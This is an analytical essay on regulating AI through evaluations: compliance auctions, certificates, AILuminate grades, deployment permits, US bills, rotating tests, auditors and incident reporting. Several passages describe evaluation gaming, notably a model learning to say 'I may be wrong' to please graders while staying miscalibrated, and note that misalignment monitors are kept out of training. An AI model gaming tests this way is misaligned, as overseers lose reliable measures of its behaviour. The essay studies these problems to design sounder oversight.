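2. Each developer decides how much to spend on compliance and submits its model. It can't get this money back, which makes the contest an "all-pay" auction.
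3. The regulator tests the models and bars any that fall below the threshold.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random. Developers may release both models in a pair, but only the more compliant one earns the premium.

With the threshold alone, a developer does best to spend exactly what the threshold costs, or to stay out if releasing the model is worth less than that. With the premium, the paper derives a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of spending from which no developer can gain by departing alone:

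spending = p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

Here p is the cost of reaching the threshold, v is what the premium is worth to this developer, and F(v) is the share of participants who value it at less than v. The last two terms together equal the developer's chance of winning times the average value of the premium to the rivals it would beat. This amount is positive, so every participant spends more than p.

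Suppose the threshold costs $5 million to reach, and developers' valuations of the premium are spread evenly between $0 and $4 million. A developer that values it at $2 million beats half of its rivals. Those it beats value the premium at $1 million on average, so it spends an extra 0.5 × $1 million = $0.5 million. A developer that values the premium at $4 million spends an extra $2 million.

In simulations, the auction raised spending on compliance by about 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a threshold alone. Participation rises because the chance of a premium makes entry worthwhile for some developers who would otherwise stay out. A 20% rise in spending does not necessarily mean a 20% rise in compliance. In the paper's experiment with face images, a more balanced mix of racial groups in the training data narrowed the gap in error rates between them. Raising the smaller group's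 share from 30% to 35% cut the gap by 2.4 points, but raising it from 45% to 50% cut it by only 0.5.

### If the regulator mismeasures

The equilibrium assumes that a higher score always reflects more compliance and that developers and the regulator test on the same kind of data. Suppose that spending $0.5 million on compliance raises a model's score by one point, while spending it on practising for the regulator's test raises the score by five points without making the model more compliant. A developer that practises for the test then outscores an honest rival with the same budget. Developers may still spend more than the threshold requires, as the theorem predicts, but spend it on test practice rather than compliance.

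A simple threshold mainly tempts developers just below it to practise in this way, but a contest also tempts those who are comfortably above the threshold. The auction is therefore most useful when the regulator already has a measure that is hard to game, and most harmful without one.

Random measurement error can also give the premium to the wrong model. If two models have true compliance levels of 0.92 and 0.90, and each test has a standard error of 0.02, the worse model wins about 24% of the time, which gives developers less reason to pay for small improvements. Bornstein and colleagues discuss a different kind of luck, in which the two best models may be drawn in the same pair. They suggest repeating the draw or paying the premium in proportion to rank, but neither change corrects a faulty score.

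They leave the design of a realistic evaluation to future work, but suggest that developers give the regulator access to the model or its weights, backed by audits and legal penalties. They cite the Future of Life Institute's safety index, in which experts grade companies on matters such as benchmark results, safeguards and plans for extreme risks, as evidence that a regulator could do the measuring. But the index is also a composite measure, and nobody has yet paid a premium based on it.

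### Certificates and grades

Certification relies on buyers to reward trustworthiness. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that AI is what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so won't pay more for good ones. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a trustworthy system and $60 for an untrustworthy one, half the systems on sale are of each kind, and making a system trustworthy costs $30. Buyers who can't tell them apart pay $80, so a careful firm keeps $50 and a careless one $80. If only trustworthy systems can get a certificate, the careful firm keeps $70 and the careless one $60. But if the careless firm can get the certificate by spending $10 on test preparation, it keeps $90 for as long as buyers believe the certificate.

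Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify how a system affects people in use, including whether it benefits them, as well as how a model performs before release. In a survey they cite of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% thought that a company which handles AI more responsibly will probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risks as good. Such investors might well pay attention to a certificate. But evidence of outcomes is slow to collect and requires a comparison, because a hospital whose patients do better after it buys a diagnostic system may also have hired more doctors that year.

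AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and privacy. MLCommons sends a chatbot thousands of prompts, has a group of judge models mark the answers, and publishes the grade. Excellent requires fewer than 0.1% unacceptable answers. The other grades compare the chatbot with reference models. Very Good means fewer than half as many unacceptable answers as the reference, and Good means from half to one and a half times as many.

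Like the multi-level schemes described earlier, grades give developers targets at several levels, but they also create several cut-offs. If the reference gives 2% unacceptable answers, a chatbot with 0.9% is rated Very Good and one with 1.1% is rated only Good. An unchanged chatbot could also drop a grade if MLCommons adopted a better reference. A good grade brings publicity and perhaps customers, but it doesn't grant any legal permission.

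### Permission for one use at a time

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that shows whether a particular system may be used in one place for one purpose, such as on a hospital's own patients. A certifying authority would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. Each score would have to reach a threshold set for that jurisdiction and field. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would have to reach it too.

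If the threshold is 80 on every measure, the authority denies permission to a system that scores 92, 88, 85, 90 and 78, even though its average is almost 87. A system that scores 83 on human control, with an interval from 78 to 88, could be approved for office work but not for surgery. The authority can also attach conditions, such as a human veto over every decision, and can withdraw the certificate after a serious incident.

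Requiring a separate minimum score on each test makes it harder for an unsafe system to pass, but it also rejects more safe systems. If a safe system has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. The authority can reduce these errors by using larger tests, which cost more.

Saparning specifies the decision rule in much more detail than the measurements. A regulator would still need a way to turn "effects on third parties" into a score such as 74 or 81. The paper also defines risk as expected harm but requires a high score on it, so the risk scale would have to be reversed. The proposal uses cryptography to show that nobody has altered the evidence since the decision, which is useful in a dispute but doesn't show that the evidence was true.

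### Power to block a model

Three proposals in the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Blocking a model is the heaviest consequence proposed for a bad result. None of the three proposals was law as of 4 December 2026.

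| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

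A good result would earn a developer permission to release a model under the MONITOR Act, but under the other two proposals it would mainly keep the developer from being blocked.

The proposals have become stricter within a few months. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, combined independent audits and incident reporting with uniform national standards, to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, and that would also have overridden state AI laws. A coalition letter published that month by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for mandatory independent evaluations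 and for standards set by the government instead of the companies, and urged senators to leave stronger state laws alone. None of the three current proposals overrides those laws.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued that only legislation could make every company accept independent monitors. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act then announced their outline on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The White House's SI Force has also given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

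Whichever proposal passes, the regulator would have to choose the tests and decide which results justify a block. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and two are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would flag an average of 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones a year. More than half of the blocks would be mistakes, and about one dangerous model would still get through every two and a half years. These error rates are a reason to hold back a model with a bad score while experts examine it, and not to treat a good score as enough to approve one.

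### Tests that change

The larger the reward or penalty, the more a developer gains from learning the test. AILuminate keeps half of its prompts hidden and publishes the other half for practice. Another approach is to write new questions for every test, which *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does for teams of agents that must follow rules while they work. One language model extracts rules from laws and company policies, a second invents a situation in which breaking a rule would help finish the task, and a third builds a mock company with databases and files. An agent might have to prepare a salary report while a supposed chief executive presses it to hurry and skip a check. Software compares every action in the log with the rules, so the agent can't pass by describing its conduct well.

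*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) also recommends newly generated tests, because a model can learn the manner that graders like. It may say "I may be wrong" at the appropriate points while its confidence remains badly matched to its accuracy. The paper proposes reporting a profile of such traits instead of a ranking.

New questions stop a model from relying on memorised old ones, but it may still recognise the style of the generator. They also make scores harder to compare, since one developer may get an easier set. The tester can estimate each question's difficulty by trying it on other models first, though this costs money and risks leaking the question. Not every public test is badly gamed. Deniz and colleagues found that the refusal rankings they checked largely held up on new prompts, though they needed those prompts to establish this.

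Secrecy makes a test hard to contest. A company that fails can't show that a question was unfair if it never sees the question, and the public can't judge whether the test measures anything worthwhile. This matters in practice because tests contain mistakes. Outside researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original tasks in the airline test that Rabanser and colleagues used. Removing those tasks raised the agents' accuracy, and also their predictability scores, since a faulty answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. If the tasks had been secret, companies could have lost certificates because of these errors.

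A regulator can keep the questions secret and still publish the definition of the property, the scoring rules and some sample questions. It can release questions it no longer uses. It can also show a company the questions it failed, or let an independent expert review them in confidence. The regulator has to replace each question it reveals, so a fair appeals process makes the test more expensive, and that expense is hard to avoid when the result can keep a product off the market.

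### Margins and auditors

Requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to clear the pass mark makes lucky passes rarer. A system whose true performance is exactly at the mark passes half the time if only its score has to reach the mark, and 2.5% of the time if the lower end of a 95% interval has to clear it. But with ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is still 22%, so the regulator also has to limit or count attempts. Large companies can meet the interval requirement more easily because they can pay for tests with enough cases to narrow the interval.

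An auditor with access to a company's training records can tell how many attempts the company made in private and whether it trained on similar questions, which a regulator can't tell from scores alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors see models' internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second relies less on what the company says. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

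Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected, and their findings would lapse when a change to the system undermined them. Companies could correct factual errors before the findings were published, which partly answers the objection that secret tests are hard to contest.

The drawbacks are cost, the risk of leaking trade secrets or model weights, and the auditors' own incentives, since an auditor paid by the company may hesitate to lose a client. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a body to audit the auditors. Much of their case rests on experience in other industries. An example from AI is the monitoring of Upstart, a lender. The monitor could test Upstart's model closely enough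 to find a fairer alternative, but it couldn't make Upstart use it.

Auditors could also verify that a company has kept some measures out of training. OpenAI voluntarily keeps its misalignment monitors out of training, although this means that training still rewards some of the behaviour they flag. Outsiders can't confirm such a policy from test scores. Even an auditor would have to check for close imitations of the official test, since a company that knows what the test measures can build its own version and train on that.

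### Checking scores against incidents

If highly rated systems cause as many accidents per million uses as poorly rated ones, the rating isn't measuring safety, even if its designers carefully protected the questions. Aviation and medical regulators have long required companies to report accidents and side effects. As of July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues found no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures in the United States, and the volunteer-run AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to serve as one.

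Such a check takes time. Suppose one system causes one serious incident per million uses and another causes two. After five million uses of each, the regulator would expect five incidents from the first and ten from the second, but about one time in eight the second would cause no more incidents than the first. Incidents also depend on who uses a system and for what, so a chatbot for nurses may have a worse record than one for pub quizzes simply because its mistakes matter more.

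Companies can also influence the number of incidents reported. A firm that looks hard for failures will report more of them than one that doesn't, and disclosing a weakness can help regulators, competitors and people who sue the firm. If a company can lose its certificate over a high count, it has a reason to classify incidents as minor or not to record them. Regulators can weaken that incentive by penalising concealment more heavily than incidents, and by collecting reports from hospitals, customers and insurers as well as the company that built the system.
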